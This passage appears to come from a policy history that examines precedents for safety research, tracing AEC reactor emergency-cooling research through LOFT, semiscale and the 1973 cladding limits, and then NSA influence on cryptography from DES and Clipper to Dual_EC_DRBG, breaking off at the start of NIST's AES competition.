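| 1964 | None | Groundbreaking for LOFT; main test due in winter 1968 |
| 1965 | 7 reactors (17%) | Redesign of LOFT's fuel; main test due in April 1969 |
| 1966 | 20 reactors (36%) | Start of a task force review of emergency cooling |
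| 1967 | 31 reactors (49%) | New purpose for LOFT; nuclear tests due from May 1971 |
| 1968 | 17 reactors (47%) | Halt to LOFT's construction in May |

The reactors were also getting bigger. A second unit at Dresden, Illinois, planned in 1965, was to produce 715 MW, and the two that the Tennessee Valley Authority chose in 1966 were 1,065 MW each. Operating experience was still limited to plants of about 200 MW or less. Manufacturers scaled up their designs on paper and added large margins for error. They had also scaled up coal plants on paper, and by the end of the decade the biggest of those were performing worse than their owners had hoped.

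Some firms changed their designs before the research was done. In 1966 the Advisory Committee's worries about melting cores led the AEC to demand better emergency cooling at new plants, and owners of reactors already under construction agreed to upgrade theirs. The regulators relied on engineering judgment and the threat of withholding a licence. In October 1966 the AEC appointed a task force, with six of its twelve members from industry. A year later it concluded that existing systems were reliable enough, though some members privately thought that many of its conclusions were judgments rather than established facts.

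### LOFT

In early 1962, the AEC planned LOFT as a single test on a small reactor, according to OECD (1990). The oil company Phillips Petroleum, which ran safety research at the AEC's Idaho site, would use ordinary commercial parts to build a reactor producing 50 MW of heat, about a sixtieth as much as a large commercial plant. The operators would break an 18-inch pipe, delay the control rods, withhold the emergency water and let the fuel melt, while instruments measured how much radioactive material escaped.

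The first setback came in 1965, when Phillips had to redesign LOFT's fuel and repeat the safety studies because manufacturers had chosen zirconium alloy instead of stainless steel for their cladding. Then Milton Shaw, the new head of the Division of Reactor Development, stopped the work when it was about 10% complete. Shaw had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, the founder of the nuclear navy, and wanted LOFT to meet much stricter quality standards. At one point the standards were so high that suppliers refused to bid for a pump. In 1967 the AEC also changed the purpose of the experiment to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent a core from melting, which required different plumbing and instruments. Construction stopped entirely from May 1968 to October 1970.

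Shaw blamed Phillips for poor management. Idaho researchers blamed Shaw, and asked why a short experiment in a remote desert needed parts fit for a submarine. Shaw answered that a faulty part could ruin the results, which was a fair point because nobody could afford to repeat the experiment many times. Walker blames management, the change of purpose, the quality rules and a shortage of money. The change of purpose was sensible, since regulators needed to know about emergency cooling more urgently than about molten fuel. But it would have delayed any contractor considerably, and the AEC made it when the rush of orders was already at its height.

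The shortage of money resulted partly from the AEC's choice to favour the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The White House would not let the budget grow, so Shaw paid for breeder safety research by cutting safety research on the water-cooled reactors that utilities were buying. Spending on the safety of water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in 1969 and $7 million in 1970, which could account for most of the fall.

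Some people in Idaho suspected Shaw of diverting money from LOFT to the breeder. LOFT's own allocation rose slowly, but higher construction costs absorbed the money. The smaller experiments that supported it suffered more, and several stopped. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* suggests that people were complacent because naval reactors had run for a decade without serious trouble, which they could take as proof that the safety problems were solved.

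Manufacturers did not fill the gap in safety research. They tested their own cooling systems and shared the cost of some government projects, but told the AEC in 1968 that they already knew enough to build safe plants. The manufacturers thought the AEC should pay for further research because the AEC and its advisers had raised the safety questions. There is little sign in this case that public funding crowded out private research.

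### The water that missed the core

While LOFT was still unfinished, researchers in Idaho ran smaller tests on a rig called semiscale. Its core was heated by electricity rather than nuclear fuel and was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The researchers heated the core, let the water escape through a simulated break and then injected emergency water.

In four tests in November and December 1970, steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core. About 90% of the water flowed out of the break. The researchers had not expected this, and reported little or no cooling.

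Defenders of existing designs had good reasons not to apply the result directly to a power plant. A commercial reactor had two to four cooling loops, so water blocked in one might arrive through another. The rig had only one loop, and its shape and proportions were also different. But the AEC relied largely on computer calculations to approve cooling systems, and these had failed to predict what happened in a fairly simple rig. One of the scientists said "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have", which was a serious problem even if every plant was safe.

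Researchers designed later tests to make scaling up less uncertain. *Experiment Data Report for Semiscale Mod-1 Test S-01-6* (Crapo, Jensen and Sackett, 1975) describes a rebuilt rig with 40 heated rods. The rig was designed as a smaller version of LOFT, scaled by volume, and was started under the same conditions as LOFT's non-nuclear tests. Researchers could check a calculation against the small rig, then against LOFT, before trusting it for a full-sized plant.

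Early in 1971, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found that cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F. Manufacturers had said that it would survive as long as it stayed below 2,700°F. The researchers also found that the cladding tubes could swell by more than 100% and obstruct the flow of water. Industry tests had suggested swelling of 60%.

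The AEC tried to keep the semiscale results quiet until its staff had studied them, and at first did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw it. The shortage of research money now became embarrassing. Stephen Hanauer, who led the staff review, learned that the semiscale rig had been taken apart for an improved version and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs.

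The *Washington Post* reported the semiscale results in May 1971, and on 19 June the AEC issued interim rules without waiting for Hanauer's final report. The calculated temperature of the cladding in an accident could not exceed 2,300°F. Manufacturers also had to assume that all emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost, an assumption taken directly from the semiscale results. Some plants would have to run at lower power to comply, with estimated cuts of 7% or 8% at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida and 2% at Indian Point II in New York. Owners of older plants had until July 1974 to improve their cooling systems.

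These power limits are clear evidence that the research shaped what firms did. The research came after firms had chosen their designs, but reducing a reactor's power is much easier than rebuilding it.

### The hearings and the 17% rule

The interim rules did not satisfy the critics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said that emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licences. The AEC held a public hearing on the rules from January 1972 to July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974), who sided with the critics, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees.

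Some of the critics' best evidence came from researchers the AEC was paying. William Cottrell, head of nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, had already warned that the 2,300°F limit might not always keep cladding from becoming brittle. At the hearing, researchers from Oak Ridge and Idaho voiced doubts about the AEC's position when the citizens' groups questioned them. Speaking up could feel risky. In 1972 a reporter for *Science* wrote that Idaho scientists had met him secretly at night on a back street and driven him to one of their homes to talk.

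The AEC announced its final rule in December 1973. It lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and added a 17% limit on how much of the cladding's thickness steam could oxidize. AEC staff based both changes on experiments with brittle zirconium.

*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) reconstructs where the 17% came from. Hobson, a researcher at Oak Ridge, heated cladding tubes in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. He fitted the broken pieces back together to judge how brittle the metal had been. Steam turns the outer parts of a tube wall into brittle layers of oxide and oxygen-rich metal. At 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water that would refill a reactor, slowly crushed rings lost all their flexibility once these layers made up 44% of the wall.

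AEC staff first proposed that 44% as the limit. They then replaced it with a 17% limit on a related measure, the share of the metal that would have reacted with steam according to a standard formula. In their calculations, a tube reached this limit before its brittle layers reached 44% of the wall, so the new limit was slightly stricter.

Manufacturers could cite other experiments in which hot, oxidised tubes survived a plunge into cold water. The commissioners found these tests reassuring but refused to base the rule on them, because nobody knew all the forces that would act on a tube inside a damaged core. Later work supported their caution. In the early 1980s, researchers in Japan clamped tubes at both ends while cooling them and found that they broke much more easily than loose ones. The 17% limit still appeared adequate for the clamped tubes and left a wide margin for loose ones. Chung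 and Garde (1979), who also struck cooled tubes with a pendulum, judged both of the AEC's limits conservative.

### A research office for the regulator

The AEC's arrangement for research was already breaking up when the rule came out. Dixy Lee Ray, who became chairman in 1973, gave a new division the safety research that Shaw had run (Idaho National Laboratory). Shaw then left the agency. In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, moving its reactor development work to a new energy agency and its licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

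Congress required the NRC to have its own research office. According to Walker's later book, *Three Mile Island*, one reason was that the AEC had delayed vital safety research in favour of other projects. The office's task was "confirmatory research", which means checking the safety of designs that firms bring to the regulator, so the choice of technology was left to the firms. But licensing staff and research staff now worked for the same commissioners, who no longer had a breeder reactor to promote. Nearly all the staff came from the AEC, so critics doubted that much would change.

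The AEC had meanwhile begun another accident study, WASH-1400. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely accidents were as well as how much harm they would do. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a plant has two emergency pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if both pumps also rely on the same power supply, which fails once in 1,000 attempts, the plant will lose both about once in 900 attempts.

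Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes Hanauer's worry at the outset: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study, known as WASH-1400, drew fierce criticism when it came out in 1975, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Physics Today reported that a separate review by physicists in 1975 called for a greatly expanded program of safety research. WASH-1400's most useful finding was that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident the AEC had concentrated on.

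LOFT ran its first nuclear test in December 1978. By then Oyster Creek had been in commercial operation for nine years. At the end of 1974, American utilities already had 233 reactors running, under construction or on order. In the test, researchers opened two valves to imitate a broken pipe and made a backup cooling system fail. Emergency water began to pour in after 17 seconds. The core reached 960°F and then cooled to about 300°F, according to Time, which put the cost at $10 million.

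Less than four months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, causing a small leak. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted, though the NRC reports no major release of dangerous radiation. LOFT later simulated this accident too. Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* reports 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985, the last of which deliberately melted a bundle of fuel, much as the planners had intended in 1962.

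### Did the delay matter?

Defenders of the AEC argue that conservative design protected the public while the research was unfinished. Its staff assumed that the largest pipe would break completely, that no emergency water would reach the core during the blowdown, and that every fuel rod would be equally hot. If doubts remained, a plant could run at lower power. Walker, who criticises the AEC for treating the semiscale results as a public relations problem, agrees that the technical questions eventually proved solvable. Temperatures in LOFT's first test stayed far below the 2,200°F limit. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held even after half the core had melted.

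This argument defends the reactors better than it defends the delay. Some of the conservatism came from the research. Without semiscale, the AEC would have had less reason to assume that early emergency water would be lost, and without Oak Ridge's experiments the manufacturers' figure of 2,700°F might have stood. No American power plant has suffered the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe, so, as with gene splicing, the clean record is little evidence of how well the systems would have coped in 1970. The accident that did happen began with a small leak and a misunderstanding in the control room. Earlier research on such leaks might have prepared the operators better, but only if it had been built into their training.

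By 1988 the accumulated results supported a looser rule. The 1973 version required owners to calculate an accident using prescribed pessimistic assumptions. The NRC now allowed realistic calculations, provided that owners estimated the uncertainty and showed that a plant would very probably stay within the 2,200°F and 17% limits, which did not change. Suppose the old method gave a peak of 2,190°F for some plant, while a realistic calculation gave 1,600°F and an upper estimate of 1,900°F. The owner could then ask to run the reactor at higher power. Some utilities were able to increase power this way, with the help of research that had forced utilities to reduce it in the 1970s.

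### Charging the licence holders

Congress also changed who paid for the research. A 1990 law required the NRC to recover nearly its whole budget from the firms it regulates, which had previously paid a smaller share. The NRC bills applicants by the hour for work on their applications. It covers general costs, including most safety research, through annual fees on licence holders, which have recently been roughly $5 million per operating reactor.

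Congress sets the NRC's budget, and fees charged to the industry then offset it. A utility can lobby for a smaller budget, but it cannot withhold its share or choose the topics, which makes it hard to suppress a study it dislikes. The scheme is an obvious precedent for levies on AI firms, but it needs an established industry to charge. Only eleven nuclear plants were operating in spring 1971. Dividing that year's research budget of about $23 million among them would have cost each about $2 million, a lot for the smaller plants. A fee on construction permits would have reached more firms and raised money when the research was most urgent.

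Fees have also given licence holders a reason to complain about research spending. A 2019 law capped annual fees for operating reactors and exempted the industry from some costs, including university research. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered hourly charges for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors.

The old experiments still matter because current rules use their results. The 1973 limits came from tests on fresh cladding, but utilities now keep fuel in their reactors much longer, which changes the metal. The NRC has sponsored research on this problem since 1997. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* notes that modern tests on heavily used fuel still copy a heating rate of 5°C per second from early studies, although a real accident would not follow that pattern. For decades the United States could not run such tests in a reactor because it had closed the Idaho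 facility that did them. World Nuclear News' *US restores loss of coolant safety testing capability* reports that another Idaho reactor can now run them, using a capsule that quickly drains the water around a piece of fuel.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to enforce the deadline by capping the hourly fees it can collect. In the same order, he told the NRC to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members had pressed in 1966 for research on melting cores, to the minimum the law requires.

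## Cryptography, 1973 to 2014: the NSA's attempts to steer a public field

The National Security Agency's (NSA) two jobs, deciphering foreign governments' messages and protecting the US government's own, conflicted at least as sharply as the AEC's. Until the 1970s the conflict hardly mattered, because few people outside governments used serious encryption. Then banks and computer companies began to want it, and for the next forty years NSA officials tried to influence what those companies could buy and sell and what scientists could publish.

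### Keys and searches

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer, the key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and a cipher is the procedure that mixes the key with the message. A good cipher stays secure even if everyone knows the procedure. US officials planned to publish all of the cipher they chose for general use, so its security had to depend on the key alone, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history from NIST, the federal standards institute.

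If the procedure has no weakness, an attacker has to try one key after another. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, and a chip that tests a million keys per second would need about 2,300 years to try them all. In 1975 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, proposed putting a million such chips in one machine, which would try every key in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 on average. The table shows how long Hellman's machine would take with keys of other lengths.

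| Key length | Where it was used or proposed | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Most exported American software in the mid-1990s | 1 second |
| 48 bits | The NSA's proposal for the Data Encryption Standard | 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | The Data Encryption Standard | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | An earlier IBM cipher for cash machines | 7 months |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | 38,000 years |
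| 128 bits | IBM's Lucifer cipher | 10 billion billion years |

Cash machines created much of the early demand for cryptography. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives the example of a thief who taps the line between a cash machine and the bank's computer. He records the message that authorises a payment, then sends copies of it until the machine is empty. Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM for help with this kind of problem in 1971.

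The NSA feared that foreign governments would buy the same products. Hellman acknowledged that the Allies had gained a great deal in the Second World War by reading enemy messages while protecting their own. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, later recalled that drug dealers were at first the only buyers of encryption besides governments. He learned about the commercial demand by visiting California and asking researchers why they cared about encryption.

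### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, publicly asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It got few responses, so it asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted a cipher. IBM already had two, a 64-bit cipher for cash machines and the 128-bit Lucifer. The NSA had reviewed both when IBM applied for patents and had chosen not to classify them, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress.

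NBS had almost no cryptographers, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the candidates. Some NSA staff opposed helping, but others argued that securing American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones. After the agency agreed, its officials also saw an advantage in one dominant standard, which might drive out competing ciphers and leave the NSA with fewer to break.

The NSA wanted a 48-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. These details became public only when the NSA declassified an internal history. In a 1979 speech, NSA director Bobby Inman had said it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Stanford Magazine judges his statements misleading at best. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had already published a milder account in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), which reported that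 the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", but that IBM had made all the decisions.

Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie campaigned for a longer key. Hellman put the cost of his key-search machine at $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford but a criminal could not. *The Data Encryption Standard*, an account by two NBS officials (Smid and Branstad 1988), reports his argument that eight more bits would put a search beyond even intelligence agencies' budgets. At an NBS workshop in August 1976, most participants thought a search machine would take two to ten years to build and then six months to ten years to find a key. Future users agreed that a longer key would have cost little more, but they considered 56 bits adequate for 10 to 15 years and worried that the government would not let them export anything stronger. NBS issued the Data Encryption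 Standard (DES) unchanged in January 1977.

The users' estimate was quite good. In July 1998, 21 years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The search was somewhat lucky, because trying every key would have taken nine days at the machine's speed of about 90 billion keys per second. Richard George, who helped evaluate DES for the NSA, said that his colleagues had never expected it to last so long and had therefore made no provision for lengthening the key (Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011)).

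### The tables inside DES

Some critics also feared that the eight tables in DES, known as S-boxes, contained a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. DES scrambles each block of 64 bits in 16 rounds. In every round, each table takes in six bits, made by combining parts of the message and the key, and gives out four. IBM published the tables but kept its reasons for choosing them secret because the NSA had asked it to.

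Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker picks two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and has them encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. At each table, both messages are combined with the same key bits, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. If a table often turns one particular difference into another, the attacker can follow the difference from round to round and eventually work out the key.

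DES proved surprisingly resistant to the attack. Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, then revealed that IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to defeat it. Under one design rule, no given change to a table's input could produce the same change in its output more than a quarter of the time. If the tables are treated as independent, an attacker who has to follow a difference through 20 of them will succeed at most about once in 4^20 attempts, or once in a trillion. Biham and Shamir's best attack needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, far more than anyone could realistically get a bank's computer to encrypt. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept the attack secret because it worked against many other ciphers, including foreign ones.

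This is good evidence against the trap door, but it is less clear how much credit the NSA deserves. Coppersmith credits IBM's team and mentions only technical advice from the agency, while the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that the NSA "indirectly assisted" with the tables. George said the cipher had to be strong because American banks and the US government would use it. The NSA recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds.

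Strong tables and a short key make sense together because anyone clever enough to find a flaw in the tables could have exploited it, whereas only those who could pay for an enormous machine could exploit a short key. Inman has since said the aim was to protect people and companies from everyone except a country that made a dedicated effort to break the code.

Firms adopted DES widely. By 1988 NBS had validated 31 versions from large and small companies, and a chip cost less than $100. A clearing system that handled $1.5 trillion in payments a week protected its messages with DES. Federal agencies had to use DES for unclassified data, but private companies chose it largely because the government had endorsed it. IBM had also agreed to license its patents without charge.

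Without the standard, IBM would probably still have sold a cipher, perhaps with a longer key. But many other companies kept their ciphers secret, and customers had no good way to judge them. Smid and Branstad cite an article whose author easily recovered and broke five such ciphers. DES probably gave most buyers a better cipher than they would otherwise have chosen, but the most careful buyers got a shorter key than they wanted.

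The NSA soon found that it could not withdraw DES. In 1984 it announced a program to replace DES with its own secret ciphers, sealed inside coated chips to prevent copying. Software versions would have been impossible, and foreign branches and customers would probably not have had access to the new ciphers. Banks had already spent heavily on DES. When NBS reviewed the standard in 1987, 31 of the 33 organisations that commented wanted to keep it for another five years, and the government agreed to do so.

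### Warnings to academics

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman introduced public-key cryptography. With an ordinary cipher such as DES, both sides must share a secret key before they can communicate. In a public-key system each person has two keys, a public one that anybody can use to encrypt messages to them and a private one that decrypts those messages, so strangers can communicate securely. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. About 7,000 people wrote to request a copy of their report.

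The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research for the US government, had supported Hellman's and Rivest's work, so one part of the government was paying for discoveries that another part wanted to keep secret. The NSA had reviewed Rivest's grant proposal, but it was worded so generally that the reviewers missed what it might lead to.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work might violate weapons export laws. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Vermeer treats the letter as the agency's own, but the Senate committee found that Meyer had written it on his own initiative. The academics still had good reason to be suspicious, because other NSA officials had been considering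 using the export laws in the same way.

Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but could not promise a court would agree. Hellman recalls being told by him that the university would defend him, but "we can't go to jail for you". The lawyer advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers in October. Hellman presented the papers while the students stood on the stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

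The dispute over grants continued after the Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed NSF to refuse anyone money, though NSA officials had raised concerns and NSF had agreed to let them review proposals. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA believed that publishing the likely results would harm national security, and it asked both men to discuss NSA funding instead, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Adleman protested, fearing that the NSA would classify his work, and he eventually got his NSF grant.

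Inman had first hoped for a law, and his lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could block publication for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. The bill had no chance in Congress. He then argued the NSA's case in public, which was unusual, and a committee of academics and officials worked out a compromise. From 1981, authors could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to ignore its comments. Hellman voted for the plan. The NSA asked for few changes, and it once helped Shamir get a secrecy order on a patent application lifted. The arrangement lasted about ten years. In Inman's words, it "fell apart" because so many people were using cryptography.

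The NSA's efforts don't seem to have kept any important discovery from companies. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman founded a firm in 1982 to sell their system, and software companies such as Lotus and Microsoft later licensed it. It is harder to judge whether the efforts prevented some research from starting. Inman also got the Office of Naval Research, another funder, to coordinate its cryptography grants with the NSA, and agencies rarely have to explain why they rejected a proposal.

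A June 1981 study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, predicted that building strong encryption into hardware would cost almost nothing within five to ten years, and that civilian and military demands would increasingly conflict, as they later did over telephones.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a small device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. The FBI worried that criminals would buy it and make wiretaps useless. American courts authorised only about 900 wiretaps that year, but investigators relied on them in drug and organised-crime cases. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which it called "a voluntary program" to improve privacy while meeting the needs of the police (ACM 1994).

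The chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. It also gave the government a way in, through a system known as key escrow:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a permanent key of its own. Officials split that key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to the Treasury, so that neither could use it alone.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new temporary key. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result along with the call, together with its serial number.
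3. Police with a court order could record the call, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their parts of the permanent key. They could then recover the temporary key and listen.

To stop callers from leaving out the police information, the receiving chip checked a 16-bit code attached to it and refused to decrypt the call if the code was wrong. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, found that 16 bits were too few. A user could send random data in place of the police information, and about one attempt in 65,536 would pass the check. The prototype card he tested could make about 26 attempts per second, so a forgery took around 42 minutes on average. The user could then encrypt the call with the full strength of Skipjack without giving the police any information they could use to decrypt it.

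An NSA official replied that a criminal would choose an easier method than Blaze's. At 42 minutes, his method was too slow for a telephone call, though not for an email or a stored file. But the reply also supported the critics' main objection, that if the chip was voluntary, anyone with something to hide could use other encryption. The government could prevent this only by banning the alternatives, which it said it did not intend to do. Officials answered, reasonably, that criminals used ordinary telephones despite knowing about wiretaps, and might use Clipper too if every shop sold it.

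That answer depended on sales, and few buyers outside the government wanted the chip. AT&T agreed to put Clipper in its device after the government promised to buy it, and the Justice Department ordered about 9,000. Other manufacturers mostly lobbied against the plan. Foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by two American agencies. *Communications Privacy*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes American vendors' fear that restrictions meant to help the police and the NSA would hurt them in world markets.

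By 1996 the government had effectively abandoned the chip and was promoting schemes in which private companies would hold the keys. These schemes did not catch on either. In 1998 the NSA declassified Skipjack, and outside cryptographers found no practical attack on the complete cipher. The cipher was good, but companies had refused it because of the escrow.

### Exporting weak keys

Export controls were the NSA's strongest tool because companies could not ignore them. The government classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and NSA staff reviewed the applications. The rules also covered technical information. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that officials applied them even to talks at open scientific meetings inside the United States, since foreigners might be listening.

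From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export software with keys of up to 40 bits. Many responded by selling two versions. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad, though many Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to download. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

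Lotus adopted a stranger compromise for its Notes software in 1996. Foreign customers got a 64-bit key, but the program attached 24 of those bits to each message, encrypted so that the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to guess only the remaining 40 bits, while everyone else faced a search almost 17 million times as long. Lotus announced the arrangement, but it still caused an outcry in Sweden in 1997, when a Swedish newspaper pointed out that government offices were using the program.

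A few companies moved the work abroad. RSA Data Security, the firm that sold the MIT system, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired local programmers to write strong encryption that American rules did not cover. Others lobbied Congress or supported court cases. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish a cipher, persuaded a federal judge in 1996 that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. The National Academies concluded in the same year that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its export controls on encryption and let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

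The export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, but Vermeer points out that determined users could still get it, and these may have been the people who worried the government most. Inman recalled that foreign demand grew more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost less than he had expected. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the export controls and how much to a lack of interest.

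Some of the damage long outlasted the rules. Designers had built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and many websites still accepted them in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could trick a browser and a server into using one. In 2023 researchers found a similar problem in TETRA, a radio standard that police forces in many countries use.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

After 2000 the NSA could no longer keep strong ciphers out of ordinary products. But every cipher needs an unpredictable key, and computers usually make keys with a random-number generator. Someone who can predict the generator's output can work out the key, however long it is.

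In 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *s*Q and uses *s*P to make the next secret number.

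In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could predict the generator's output if they knew a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. Given some output, that person could try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits to recover *s*Q, then multiply it by *d* to get *s*P. That would reveal the next secret number and everything the generator produced from then on. Nobody else could find *d* or tell whether anyone knew it. The NSA had supplied both points and had not shown how it chose them.

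Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone, and the standard stayed in force for years. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. *The New York Times* identified Dual_EC_DRBG as one of those standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using it, and in April 2014 NIST removed it from its recommendations.

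Most firms had ignored the generator because it was far slower than the alternatives. Some included it as an option, since government customers wanted products that met the whole standard. OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, contained a certified version with a bug that stopped it from working at all, and apparently no one had noticed. RSA Security, the successor to RSA Data Security, was the important exception. It had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its developer toolkit in 2004, two years before NIST approved it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that included making the generator the default. The company denied ever knowingly putting a back door in its products.

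The NSA has never confirmed that it knew *d*. If it did, its defenders can argue that this kind of back door was much safer than a weak cipher, because only the holder of *d* could use it. Foreign governments and terrorists buy the same commercial products as everyone else, so an agency that has to read their messages will look for a way into those products.

The Juniper Networks case is a serious problem for this argument. Juniper, which made security equipment for companies and governments, used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q. In 2012 someone secretly replaced that Q in Juniper's software, presumably with one for which they knew *d*, which let them use the existing back door instead of building a new one. Juniper did not find the change until December 2015.

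### Two jobs in one agency

The S-boxes and the points P and Q looked much alike from the outside, because in both cases a public standard contained numbers that the NSA had influenced and nobody would explain. The secrecy hid a strength in the S-boxes and very probably a weakness in the points. Critics were too suspicious of the S-boxes, and RSA Security was not suspicious enough of the points. Neither could work out, just from knowing that the NSA had two jobs, which one its staff were doing.

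In 1987 Congress made NBS, renamed NIST in 1988, responsible for the security standards of civilian agencies, but most of the government's cryptographers still worked for the NSA, so NIST continued to depend on the NSA's advice. In 2014 outside experts who reviewed the Dual_EC_DRBG affair urged NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own and to feel free to reject that advice. NIST had already chosen the replacement for DES differently, through an open international competition.

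The value of reading foreign messages is also easier to see than the harm from leaving domestic ones exposed. An intelligence agency knows what it has learned from weak ciphers, but it rarely finds out what its adversaries have taken from American companies through them. Inman came to think he had got the balance wrong. After hackers stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter, he said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could reach private companies.

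There is an argument for having one agency both break ciphers and protect communications, since people who break ciphers are good at finding flaws in their own side's ciphers. The IBM team needed that kind of knowledge to design the S-boxes. Nevertheless, in December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged that branch with the one that collects foreign intelligence.

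## Cryptography by open competition: AES and the post-quantum standards

By 1997 the 56-bit key of DES was plainly too short to be secure, and many cryptographers had never trusted the way the government chose that cipher. NIST held a public contest to find a successor, rather than asking the NSA for one, and anyone could enter a cipher or attack the entries. It has used the same approach since, most importantly to find encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break.

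### The AES contest

In January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked the public what to require. It issued the formal call in September. A candidate had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Its designers had to explain their design choices and agree to give up royalties worldwide if they won. NIST said it would judge security first, then efficiency (mainly speed and memory use), then flexibility and simplicity.

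Fifteen candidates met the requirements in August 1998. The entrants included IBM, Deutsche Telekom, the Japanese telephone company NTT and small groups of academics. NIST asked everyone to look for weaknesses, and the entrants had the strongest incentive because breaking a rival's cipher would eliminate a competitor. At the first conference, Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and four others broke Deutsche Telekom's cipher on the day its designers presented it.

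A year later NIST cut the field to five:

- MARS, from IBM
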